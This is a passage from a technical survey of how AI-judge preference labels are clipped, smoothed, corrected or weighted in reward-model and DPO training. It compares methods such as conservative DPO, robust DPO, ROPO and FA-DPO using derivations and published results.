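The policy trained on soft labels became evasive, while the one trained on hard labels did not. Kundu and colleagues think the missing helpfulness data was the main cause. The hard-label policy did nearly as well as the clipped-label one in crowdworkers' comparisons. The principles also differed, so this isn't a clean test of clipping, but it shows that a policy can avoid this problem without clipped labels.

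### Why a narrow range could help

On saturated labels, clipping is almost the same as label smoothing, which mixes every label with 0.5:

smoothed label = (1 − 2e)p + e

Smoothing with e = 0.4 turns a hard label of 1 into 0.6 and a label of 0.999 into 0.5998, while clipping to 0.4–0.6 turns both into 0.6. The methods differ more on moderate labels such as 0.55, which smoothing turns into 0.51 and clipping leaves unchanged. Nearly all of the reasoning judge's labels in the *Constitutional AI* experiment were close to 0 or 1, so it is evidence about smoothing as much as about clipping.

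Now suppose the reward model can't distinguish a group of pairs, and the judge is wrong on a share q of them, always with near-certain labels. After clipping to 0.4–0.6, the average label for the better response is

0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q

The table shows the resulting target gaps, along with those for hard labels and a range of 0.2–0.8.

| Judge's error rate | Gap from hard labels | Gap after clipping to 0.2–0.8 | Gap after clipping to 0.4–0.6 |
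|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With hard labels, the gap grows with the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right, so reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% adds 2.31. With labels clipped to 0.4–0.6, the same improvement adds less than 0.01. Near 0.5, the logit of p is approximately 4(p − 0.5), so the gap is nearly linear in the error rate q, at about 0.4 − 0.8q. IPO also gives a reward that is linear in the probability of winning, but by changing the loss rather than the labels.

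Clipping limits the damage from a judge that is consistently wrong. The reward model still scores the wrong response higher, as it would with any softening, but the gap stops growing at 0.41, whereas with hard labels it grows for as long as training continues. The same limit applies when a reward model memorises individual wrong labels.

Calibration alone probably doesn't explain why clipping labels to 0.4–0.6 worked better than clipping them to 0.2–0.8. A label of 0.6 is calibrated only if the judge is right on 60% of the pairs where it is almost certain. Bai and colleagues report that language models were right on well over 90% of an earlier, easier set of comparison questions. Accuracy on the training pairs may have been lower, but if it was anywhere near 80%, the narrower range made the labels less calibrated. The improvement may therefore have come from the smaller rewards.

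### Softer labels or smaller rewards

If a judge gives 0.999 on every pair of a certain kind, clipping its labels to the range 0.4–0.6 reduces the target reward gap from 6.91 to 0.41, a factor of 17. If every gap shrank by this factor, the optimal policy would be the same as if the developer had kept the original rewards and multiplied the KL coefficient β by 17. A policy trained on clipped labels could therefore be milder only because the KL penalty keeps it closer to its starting model.

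A uniform change in the size of the rewards has no effect if the training code divides them by their standard deviation before subtracting the KL penalty. Bai and colleagues took their reinforcement learning settings from an earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. That paper uses the reward model's score directly as the reward and lists no normalisation among its settings, so clipping probably did make the rewards smaller.

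The KL penalty in those settings was very weak, however. The coefficient β was 0.001 and the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. A penalty of 0.1 is about 1% of a gap of 6.91 and a quarter of a gap of 0.41. Clipping made the penalty larger relative to the gap, but it is still unlikely to have constrained the policy much.

The penalty can matter much more in other setups. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's study of the same general method, found that human ratings of the policy were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2. In such a setup, a developer who clips the labels without retuning β could easily end up with a value that is no longer the best.

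Smaller rewards can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the rewards for a policy's responses vary little, the objective is nearly flat and reinforcement learning improves the policy slowly. Dividing every reward by 17 divides the variance by about 290. A run with a fixed number of steps might then end before the policy becomes harsh or formulaic, but stopping a run with unclipped labels earlier could have the same benefit. Optimisers that rescale small gradients would reduce this slowdown.

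Clipping may also have changed the balance between the two kinds of data. Bai and colleagues clipped the AI labels for harmlessness but used hard human labels for helpfulness. At the start of training, each human label therefore had a gradient of 0.5 and each clipped label had a gradient of 0.1. Human labels accounted for about 79% of the summed gradient sizes over the whole dataset, compared with 43% if nothing had been clipped. Clipping also lowered the maximum size of the harmlessness gaps but not of the helpfulness gaps. If the exaggerated replies came from optimising too much for harmlessness, this shift could have reduced them, and normalising the combined reward would not undo the shift.

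This explanation fits the finding that the narrower range worked better, but some evidence contradicts it. The final policy trained on clipped labels was slightly less helpful and more harmless than the one trained on soft labels, and a shift toward helpfulness should do the opposite. The difference between the judges could explain this result.

Bai and colleagues do not report two simple comparisons that would help separate these explanations. A developer could train a policy with the unclipped reward model after dividing its scores by a constant, so that they vary as much as the clipped model's scores. If this policy is just as mild as the one trained with the clipped model, the size of the rewards explains the benefit. To test the balance between datasets, the developer could leave the AI labels unclipped and multiply their loss by 0.2, which gives them the same initial gradient as labels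 clipped to 0.4–0.6.

### Later evidence

Researchers have done little to test clipping since 2022. Kundu and colleagues clipped the labels for one of their reward models to 0.4–0.6 to match *Constitutional AI*, and did not compare other ranges. Lee and colleagues also had their judge explain its reasoning, but they trained on soft labels averaged over both orders of the responses and describe no clipping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still lists overconfidence in the AI judge among the things that can distort what a policy learns. No published experiment appears to have clipped AI preference labels to several ranges and reported scores for each.

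The closest is by Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, who generated harmful text for safety testing. They compared no clipping with ranges of 0.2–0.8, 0.3–0.7 and 0.4–0.6. But they clipped the reward model's own predicted probability inside the loss and left the labels hard:

L(Δ) = −log(clip(σ(Δ), 0.4, 0.6))

When the predicted probability of the preferred response is between 0.4 and 0.6, the gradient is the same as for an ordinary hard label. Outside that range, the clipped probability is constant, so the gradient is zero. As with clipped labels, a pair stops widening its own gap at 0.41, but if other pairs widen it further, nothing pulls it back. If the model wrongly gives the preferred response a probability below 0.4, the pair has no effect on training. This could protect the model from some bad labels, but it also prevents good labels from correcting its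 worst mistakes. The loss that Fang and colleagues give makes gradients vanish everywhere outside the range, although they say their method prevents vanishing gradients.

With the range of 0.4–0.6, the coherence of the policy's text rose from 2.82 to 3.24 on a 1-to-5 scale, and its diversity score rose from 3.83 to 5.46. The AI judge that rated coherence, Llama3-70B, had also ranked the responses used to train the reward model. Fang and colleagues also didn't separate the effect of clipping from that of smaller rewards. Their results are weak evidence that limiting reward gaps can help, and don't show which range to use for labels.

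### What clipping costs

Clipping removes differences in confidence beyond the limits of the allowed range. With a range of 0.4–0.6, a pair where one response contains dangerous instructions and a pair where one response is slightly better written can both get a label of 0.6. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) criticises hard labels for ignoring how much better the preferred response is, and the same criticism applies to labels clipped to the limit of a narrow range.

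This matters when a response is better in one way and worse in another. Suppose the judge correctly gives safe responses a 0.99 probability of being preferred to dangerous ones, and well-written responses a 0.6 probability of being preferred to clumsy ones, and the reward model adds up the effects. Without clipping, avoiding danger adds 4.60 to the reward and each improvement in style adds 0.41, so it would take twelve improvements in style to outweigh a dangerous passage. After clipping to 0.4–0.6, two are enough. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that it may be better to penalise bad behaviour more strongly than the raw score does, to improve the worst responses, whereas narrow clipping weakens the penalty.

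Clipping preserves some information because the judge is more consistent on some kinds of pairs than on others. If the judge is right 99% of the time on one kind and 60% on another, labels clipped to 0.4–0.6 still give average reward gaps of 0.40 and 0.08. But clipping makes error rates of 1% and 0.1% almost impossible to tell apart, and this is the kind of difference that matters most for rare, serious failures.

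Clipping also changes what the reward model's scores mean. A gap of 0.41 between two responses normally predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 60% of the time. After clipping, that may be the largest gap the model learns, even on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. Multiplying the scores by a constant fitted to human votes can correct their average size, but it can't restore the differences that clipping removed.

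Clipping also makes training progress harder to judge. If every label is 0.4 or 0.6, the lowest possible loss is 0.673, while a reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693. Training can therefore improve on that model's loss by only about 0.02, so a developer should track accuracy on human-labelled pairs instead of loss.

### Setting the range

A developer can choose the range by measuring how often the judge is right when it is most confident:

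1. Prepare the labels exactly as for training, including any averaging and fitted correction, but don't clip them yet.
2. Collect human choices on several hundred pairs, with extra pairs from the most confident labels, and look for the level of confidence above which accuracy stops improving.
3. Set c to the judge's accuracy above that level, and the lower edge to 1 − c.
4. Check clear safety violations and other important categories separately, and give them a wider range if the judge's accuracy supports it.
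5. Compare the spread of reward scores before and after clipping, and retune β if the training code doesn't normalise rewards.

In the earlier example, the judge is right on 85% of the pairs it labels 0.9 and 95% of those it labels 0.999. Clipping at 0.95 gives the 0.999 pairs a target gap of 2.94, which matches their accuracy. The 0.9 labels don't change, so their target gap stays at 2.20, above the 1.73 that matches their accuracy. The best single temperature did worse on both groups, with gaps of 3.73 and 1.19. If the judge is overconfident on labels well short of the extremes, the developer can fit a correction first and use clipping only to set the maximum label.

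The judge's measured accuracy will be uncertain. If the judge is right on 184 of 200 confident pairs, its measured accuracy is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 95%. Clipping labels at 0.87 gives a target reward gap of 1.90 between the two responses, while clipping at 0.95 gives a target of 2.94. The lower limit is safer if the judge's mistakes seem systematic, because the reward model will learn those mistakes.

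If the judge's mistakes are random and average out over similar pairs, even clipping labels at its accuracy overcorrects. For the judge that is right on 95% of its confident pairs, clipping at 0.95 gives an average reward gap of 2.25. Unclipped labels of 0.999 would give 2.93, almost exactly the gap its accuracy supports. Real data usually contains both mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't, so it's worth also trying a wider clipping range.

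This procedure would give a range of 0.4–0.6 only if the judge were barely better than chance on its most confident pairs. A developer who has a more accurate judge but wants milder responses should first try raising β or stopping reinforcement learning earlier, since both preserve the differences between labels.

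## Smoothing the labels

Clipping changes only the labels beyond a limit, whereas label smoothing changes every label, from p to (1 − 2e)p + e. A hard label of 1 becomes 1 − e, and a hard label of 0 becomes e. With e = 0.1, soft labels change as follows:

| Label | Smoothed label | Target gap before | Target gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 2.94 | 1.82 |
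| 0.99 | 0.892 | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 6.91 | 2.19 |

The smallest gap shrinks by about a fifth and the largest by about two-thirds. No target gap can exceed the logit of 1 − e, which is 2.20 here, the same ceiling as clipping at 0.9. Smoothing never makes two different labels equal, but it leaves the target gaps for 0.99 and 0.999 only 0.08 apart.

If all the labels are hard, the e that minimizes log loss on human-labelled pairs is the judge's error rate. If the labels are soft, the developer has to fit e. The earlier judge is right on 85% of the pairs it labels 0.9 and 95% of those it labels 0.999. The best e for this judge is about 0.052, which gives target gaps of 1.80 and 2.89. The gaps that match its accuracy are 1.73 and 2.94, so smoothing is closer overall than either the best temperature (1.19 and 3.73) or clipping at 0.95 (2.20 and 2.94). Smoothing suits this judge because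 its accuracy is about five percentage points below its confidence at both levels. Smoothing would do worse for a judge that is calibrated at 0.8 and overconfident only at 0.999, because it would soften the 0.8 labels too.

### Checking what the smoothing parameter means

Papers and software define the smoothing parameter in different ways. In ordinary classification, it is often the weight on a uniform distribution over the classes, so with two classes a value of 0.1 turns a label of 1 into 0.95. If the parameter is the weight on the reversed label, the same value gives 0.9. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) first uses α for the weight on the reversed label, then for the weight on the original one. It reports smoothing the least trustworthy pairs with α at 0.05 and 0.2. An α of 0.05 is light smoothing under the first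 definition but almost reverses the label under the second.

A developer can check an implementation by finding the reward gap that minimises the loss on a single pair with a hard label. If the software treats a parameter of 0.1 as e, the minimum is at 2.20. A minimum at 2.94 means the software spreads the 0.1 over both classes, and one at −2.20 means it uses 0.1 as the weight on the original label.

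### Conservative DPO

The same smoothing can go into the loss. For a pair with a hard label, let Δ be the reward gap in favour of the response labelled as better. The smoothed loss mixes the usual loss, L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ), with the loss for the reversed label, L(−Δ):

(1 − e)L(Δ) + eL(−Δ)

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell with applying this loss to DPO under the name conservative DPO. The loss's gradient with respect to the gap Δ is σ(Δ) − (1 − e), so the upward push on Δ from each pair is smaller by e than under the ordinary loss. The push reaches zero when Δ equals the logit of 1 − e, and above that value, training on the pair reduces Δ.

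A finite gap can still allow a very large change in the policy. With e = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the odds multiplier at the ceiling is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Raising e to 0.4 would lower it to about 58. A model trained with conservative DPO can also fit preferences well while generating worse text.

### Smoothing is not noise correction

Developers often smooth labels because they suspect that some are wrong. Suppose raters prefer the first response with probability p, and a random error then reverses each label with probability e. The share of labels that favour the first response is

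(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that with unlimited data, ordinary DPO learns this probability. The label-smoothing formula gives the same probability, so random flips have already smoothed the labels before training starts. A developer who smooths them again shrinks the preference a second time.

Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, goes the other way. It subtracts the reversed loss and rescales:

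[(1 − e)L(Δ) − eL(−Δ)] / (1 − 2e)

On average over the random flips, this equals the loss on the original labels. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the methods give:

| Labels and loss | Learned probability | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, ordinary loss | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| Flipped labels, smoothed loss | 0.756 | 1.13 |
| Flipped labels, robust DPO | 0.9 | 2.20 |

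Robust DPO does the reverse of label smoothing and makes every label more extreme. Its gradient is the one an ordinary loss would have if a label of 1 were replaced by (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and a label of 0 by −e/(1 − 2e). When e = 0.1, these values are 1.125 and −0.125. Neither is a possible probability, but they average to the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 0.9 and 10% of labels are flipped, 82% of the observed labels are 1, and the average is 0.82 × 1.125 − 0.18 × 0.125 = 0.9.

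Another correction puts the flips into the model's prediction:

−log((1 − e)σ(Δ) + eσ(−Δ))

If σ(Δ) = 0.9, the model predicts that 82% of labels will favour the first response after flipping. This matches the data, so this loss also recovers 0.9. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average value differs from the loss on the original labels, but its minimum is still correct if flips actually occur at rate e.

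The two corrections behave very differently when the model disagrees with a label. The table shows how strongly a hard label widens its gap when e = 0.1.

| Model's probability for the response labelled better | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Robust DPO | Flips in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
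| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

When the prediction includes the chance that a label was flipped, a label to which the model assigns almost no probability has little effect on training, because the loss treats it as a flip. This protects an accurate model from wrong labels, but it also means that correct labels do little to fix a model that is confidently wrong.

### What the correction costs

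Robust DPO amplifies the effect of every label, right or wrong, and relies on the right ones outnumbering the wrong ones. The learned preferences therefore vary more from one sample of data to another. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), so keeping the same bound takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data.

| Flip rate | A label of 1 acts like | A label of 0 acts like | Data needed, relative to no flips |
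|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 25 times |

These figures apply when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features and the starting model's responses cover those features well. For neural networks, the bound includes another term that more data does not remove.

The method also needs the flip rate. With p = 0.9 and a true flip rate of 0.1, a developer who assumes 0.05 gets a probability of 0.856 and a gap of 1.78. Assuming 0.15 gives a probability of 0.957 and a gap of 3.11. Assuming 0.2 gives 1.03, which exceeds 1, so no finite gap minimises the loss. Overestimating the flip rate is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it. If the model memorises individual pairs, there is no finite minimum even with the correct rate, because with a label of 1.125 the loss keeps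 falling as the gap widens.

### Early tests with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews. They gave GPT-2 Large the first 20 tokens of a review, had it write four continuations, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept 10,000 clear preferences for training and reversed 40% of them at random. The table gives the average true reward of the resulting policies.

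| Labels and loss | DPO | Separate reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The correction did best both times, but smoothing helped with a separate reward model and hurt with DPO. One possible reason is that smoothing greatly shrinks the reward gaps at this noise level. With 40% flips, even a unanimous preference has an average label of 0.6, and smoothing with e = 0.4 lowers that to 0.52, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.08. A DPO policy trained toward such a small gap barely changes from its starting model, while reinforcement learning can still optimize a small reward if the KL penalty is weak.

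They also used Anthropic's human preference data without adding label flips. Robust DPO did best on held-out pairs with e = 0.1, so they used the same value for conservative DPO. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the evaluator, robust DPO raised the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, ordinary DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favours robust DPO over smoothing, because they chose e for robust DPO and reused it for conservative DPO.

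Liang and colleagues compared the same methods with their own, ROPO. They used UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from scores that GPT-4 assigned, and human preferences between summaries, and reversed up to 40% of the labels at random. These are win rates for Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 as the evaluator:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% flips |
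|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 49.4% |
| Robust DPO | 87.0% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 75.8% |

Robust DPO was only slightly better than ordinary DPO with 40% of the labels flipped and slightly worse with none flipped. The figures for conservative DPO are hard to interpret because Liang and colleagues print its loss with the larger weight on the reversed label, which would train the policy to prefer the worse response. This may be a misprint, but if the code contained the same mistake, their results don't measure the effect of smoothing.

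### ROPO's tolerance for flips

ROPO combines a different loss with filtering. The loss adds a second term to the ordinary one:

4a/(1 + a)² × [L(Δ) + a × σ(−Δ)]

Here, a is a constant, usually 14. The added term is the probability that the model assigns to the response labelled as worse. This probability can't exceed 1, which limits the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's prediction. When the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the response labelled as better, the label's force is 0.28, compared with 1.00 at a probability of 0.5.

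During training, ROPO also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then samples three new responses to the prompt from each removed pair, treats them as worse than the two original responses, and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate by 3.7 percentage points, and filtering added 1.7. These results suggest that the new loss contributes more than filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method.

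ROPO is robust to flipped labels but poorly calibrated. Liang and colleagues prove that the added term alone is lowest when the model is certain of whichever response most raters prefer. Random flips below 50% don't change which response that is, but the term's minimum is also the same whether 55% or 95% of raters prefer it. With both terms and a = 14, a preference of 0.6 produces a learned probability of 0.885, so the reward gap is 2.04 instead of 0.41. This makes the loss unsuitable for reducing exaggerated reward gaps, even if its win rate is high.

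### Why an AI judge's errors are not random flips

Random label flips are equally common in every kind of pair, but an AI judge's errors are partly systematic. A judge that prefers flattery may be wrong on only 10% of pairs overall and still be wrong on nearly all pairs where the worse response flatters the user.

Suppose the judge gives hard labels, and the reward model can recognise flattery. On the misjudged pairs, every label for the better response is 0. Smoothing with e = 0.1 raises the label to 0.1, which limits the reward gap in favour of the worse response to 2.20. Robust DPO with the same e treats the label as −0.125, so the gap grows faster than with the ordinary loss and has no limit. The correction relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, but all the labels on these pairs are wrong.

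Correction is better suited than smoothing to random errors when the model averages over similar pairs, because smoothing makes the reward gaps too small and correction can restore them. When errors are systematic, or the model memorises single pairs, smoothing reduces the damage and correction adds to it. An overconfident judge usually causes this second problem. Its soft labels also give no direct estimate of the flip rate, since a judge can assign a probability of 0.999 to every pair and be wrong on 5% or 30% of them.

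### Setting labels by preference strength

One value of e softens obvious pairs and close ones alike, so several researchers have tried adjusting the labels pair by pair. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same human preferences, changing only the order of the data. For each pair, they averaged the ten gaps in favour of the response that people had chosen. If s is this average, the new label for the chosen response is

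p = σ(s)

The method can itself produce saturated labels, close to 0 or 1. In one pair from Anthropic's data, about how to study for a test, the annotator preferred "That's a tough one." to a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap was −5.86, which gives a label of 0.003 and almost completely reverses the annotator's choice. A refusal to reveal a singer's address had a gap of 9.16 over a response that offered it, which gives a label of 0.9999. Two similar questions about a running routine had a gap of only 0.003, which gives a label of 0.50.

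About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average gap. To check whether these pairs were mislabeled, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel validation pairs and sorted them by average gap. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice on 96% of the pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54% in the group near zero, and 16% in the group with the lowest gaps.

They then trained Llama-2-7B policies and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare their responses. On 100 harmlessness prompts, the policy based on the new labels won 69 comparisons against ordinary RLHF, tied 24 and lost 7. On 100 helpfulness prompts, it won 24 and lost 16. Reversing the labels with the lowest gaps alone did nearly as well on harmlessness, with 66 wins and 10 losses, so most of that improvement may have come from correcting wrong labels rather than from grading the strength of each preference. Many of the researchers also worked on *Secrets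 of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, so the two papers' support for soft labels is not independent.

A serious weakness of this method is that it can amplify an AI judge's biases. Ten models trained on the same biased labels will all learn the bias. If they score a flattering response 5 points higher than the alternative, the new label is 0.993, even if the judge's original label was only 0.9. Disagreement among the models can reveal the effects of data order, but not an error that all of them learned.

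### Smoothing by the rate of disagreement

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, choose the amount of smoothing from the model's own record during training. Their method, Confidence Aware Label Smoothing, sorts pairs into bins by how far the model's probability is from 0.5. The smoothing for a bin is the share of earlier pairs in it on which the model's choice differed from the label:

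e = (e₀N + number of disagreements) / (N + number of pairs)

e₀ is a starting value, and N sets how slowly the estimate moves away from it. Suppose e₀ is 0.1, N is 100, and the model has disagreed with the labels on 220 of the 1,000 pairs in a bin. Then e = (10 + 220) / 1,100 = 0.21, and a hard label of 1 becomes 0.79. Training already computes these probabilities, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

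The theoretical argument concerns the gradient from one label. Without smoothing, this gradient is right on average but varies a lot, because each hard label is either 0 or 1. With e = 0.5, it doesn't vary, but it also doesn't depend on the label. If the true preference is q, the value of e that minimises the squared error for a single label is 2q(1 − q), or 0.18 when q = 0.9. If the model averages the labels of ten similar pairs, the best e falls to 0.027, and with 100 pairs it falls to 0.003, because averaging reduces the variation but not the bias from smoothing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend to larger batches.

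Even a perfect estimate makes the model underconfident about human preferences. Huang and colleagues show that when the true preference q is above 0.5, the model learns a probability of 1 − 2q + 2q². The table compares this with constant smoothing.

| True preference | Gap without smoothing | Gap with constant e = 0.1 | Gap with confidence-aware smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
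| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 3.90 |

Confidence-aware smoothing shrinks weak preferences most and leaves near-certain ones almost unchanged. This makes sense if more confident labels are more reliable. But if a judge is consistently wrong about flattery, the reward model soon learns to agree with the judge, so the two disagree less often and the smoothing disappears.

In experiments on UltraFeedback and the instruction dataset Orca, policies with 7 billion and 15 billion parameters won more comparisons than they lost against DPO with constant smoothing, as judged by GPT-4 and ArmoRM. GPT-4 also scored the responses in UltraFeedback, so its verdicts can't reveal errors they share with those labels. The paper reports the win rates only in bar charts. It also limits a parameter to below 0.5 but gives it starting values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. These are probably weights on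 the original label, in which case 1.0 means no smoothing at the start.

### Letting the model rewrite its labels

Another method from 2024, Iterative Data Smoothing, responds to the finding that reward models get worse after the first epoch. After each epoch, it moves the labels toward the model's own predictions:

new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × model's probability

The constant b sets how fast the labels move toward the model's predictions. If seven of ten similar hard labels favour the first response and the model predicts 0.7, all ten labels drift toward 0.7. Later epochs then train the model less strongly to memorise which three favoured the second response. This is a sensible way to treat random errors, because the model's prediction combines information from many pairs.

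Letting a model rewrite its labels can also erase the evidence against a bias. Suppose a judge wrongly prefers flattery in nine of ten similar pairs, and the model gives the flattering response a probability of 0.9 in all ten. With b = 0.5, the one correct label rises from 0 to 0.45 after one epoch, 0.68 after two and 0.79 after three. The average label stays at 0.9, so the gap does not grow at first. But from the second epoch on, the label that was correct also favors the flattering response, and the model can no longer use it to learn what made that pair different. If the model overshoots and predicts 0.95, the average rises too. A developer who lets a model rewrite its labels should keep the originals and check the new ones against human choices not used in training.

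### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, provide a later test of these methods under errors that are not uniform. Their own method, FA-DPO, uses the loss that puts flips into the model's prediction, but estimates a separate flip rate for every pair:

e = σ(w · features + constant)

The small error model's features are each response's length, log-probability under the policy, and implicit reward. After a warm-up period, training alternates between the error model and the policy. When e is 0.5, the pair has no effect. When e is above 0.5, the method treats the label as probably reversed and trains toward the opposite preference.

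Xu and colleagues created errors by building a random error model from similar features and reversing every label for which it gave a flip probability above 0.8. They adjusted the model to control the share of labels reversed. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs with 40% of labels reversed. HH Golden is a version of Anthropic's data in which the better and worse responses are easy to tell apart.

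| Method | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Pythia-1B, HH Golden | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 58.6% | 65.0% | 62.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 53.9% | 60.9% | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| Robust DPO | 47.7% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| ROPO | 54.1% | 62.0% | 66.6% | 64.4% |
| FA-DPO | 70.8% | 98.8% | 78.9% | 78.5% |

Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in three of the four settings, and conservative DPO did only slightly better than ordinary DPO. One would expect this if a policy can learn the errors instead of averaging them out. ROPO lost most of the advantage it had shown with random flips.

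FA-DPO's large lead is less informative because the simulated errors came from the kind of rule it fits. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving its error model only the length features, but length alone explained the estimated errors well. The correlation between a pair's average length and its estimated flip probability was 0.95. The gains in generated text were less consistent than the gains in accuracy. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate was 12 percentage points above the next-best method's for Llama-3.1-8B and 14 points above for Mistral-7B, about the same as its leads in accuracy. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, it led by less than 3 points in win rate, compared with 17 in accuracy. An AI judge produced UltraFeedback's original labels for both the training and test sets, so the experiment measures recovery from the added flips, not from the judge's own mistakes.

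FA-DPO would need changes before it could correct a typical AI judge. Its features don't depend on which response the label favours. For example, it uses the absolute difference in length, so it estimates the same flip rate whether the judge chose the longer or the shorter response. But a judge biased toward length is much more likely to be wrong when it chooses the longer one. A developer could add a feature for that, but couldn't tell from the labels alone whether longer responses win because the judge is biased or because they are better. A true preference of 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.2 produces the same labels as a true preference of 0.74 with no flips. To separate the two, the developer needs human choices on pairs where the suspected bias favours the worse response.

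## Weighting pairs by confidence instead of softening the target

A developer can keep the label hard and weight each pair by the judge's confidence. Correcting, clipping and smoothing instead change the label, and with it the reward gap at which training stops. The usual weight is 2p − 1, where p is the judge's probability for the response it prefers. The weight is 0 for a tie (p = 0.5), 0.2 when p is 0.6, and 0.98 when p is 0.99.

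Weighting a hard label is closely related to training on a soft one. If Δ is the gap in favour of the response the judge prefers and L(Δ) is the hard-label loss, the soft-label loss splits into two parts:

pL(Δ) + (1 − p)L(−Δ) = (2p − 1)L(Δ) + (1 − p)[L(Δ) + L(−Δ)]

The part in square brackets is twice the loss for a tie, and it is lowest when the gap is zero. A label of 0.55 therefore acts like 0.1 of a hard label plus 0.9 of a tie. Weighting keeps the hard-label term but drops the tie term. The tie term stops the gap from growing, so without it a weighted pair has no finite target gap, however low the judge's confidence was.

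### The geometric-averaged loss

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* puts the weight inside the sigmoid. It starts from the DPO loss and replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both. If π₁ and π₂ are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, π₁ becomes π₁^p π₂^(1−p), and π₂ becomes π₁^(1−p) π₂^p. The difference between their logarithms is then

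[p log π₁ + (1 − p) log π₂] − [(1 − p) log π₁ + p log π₂] = (2p − 1)(log π₁ − log π₂)

The same replacement in the starting model produces the same factor, so it multiplies the whole gap:

loss = −log σ((2p − 1)Δ)

The derivation ignores the normalising constants that would make the averages true probabilities. The loss is ordinary DPO when p = 1 and constant when p = 0.5, so a pair with p = 0.5 has no effect.

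The upward push on the gap Δ is 1 − σ(Δ) in ordinary DPO, p − σ(Δ) in conservative DPO with soft labels, and (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)Δ)) in geometric DPO. A negative number in the table means that training on the pair shrinks the gap.

| Current gap | Ordinary DPO | Conservative, p = 0.55 | Geometric, p = 0.55 | Conservative, p = 0.95 | Geometric, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
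| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The conservative and geometric losses start with the same gradient and then diverge. When the label is 0.55, conservative DPO shrinks a gap of 2 toward its target of 0.20, while geometric DPO keeps widening it slowly.

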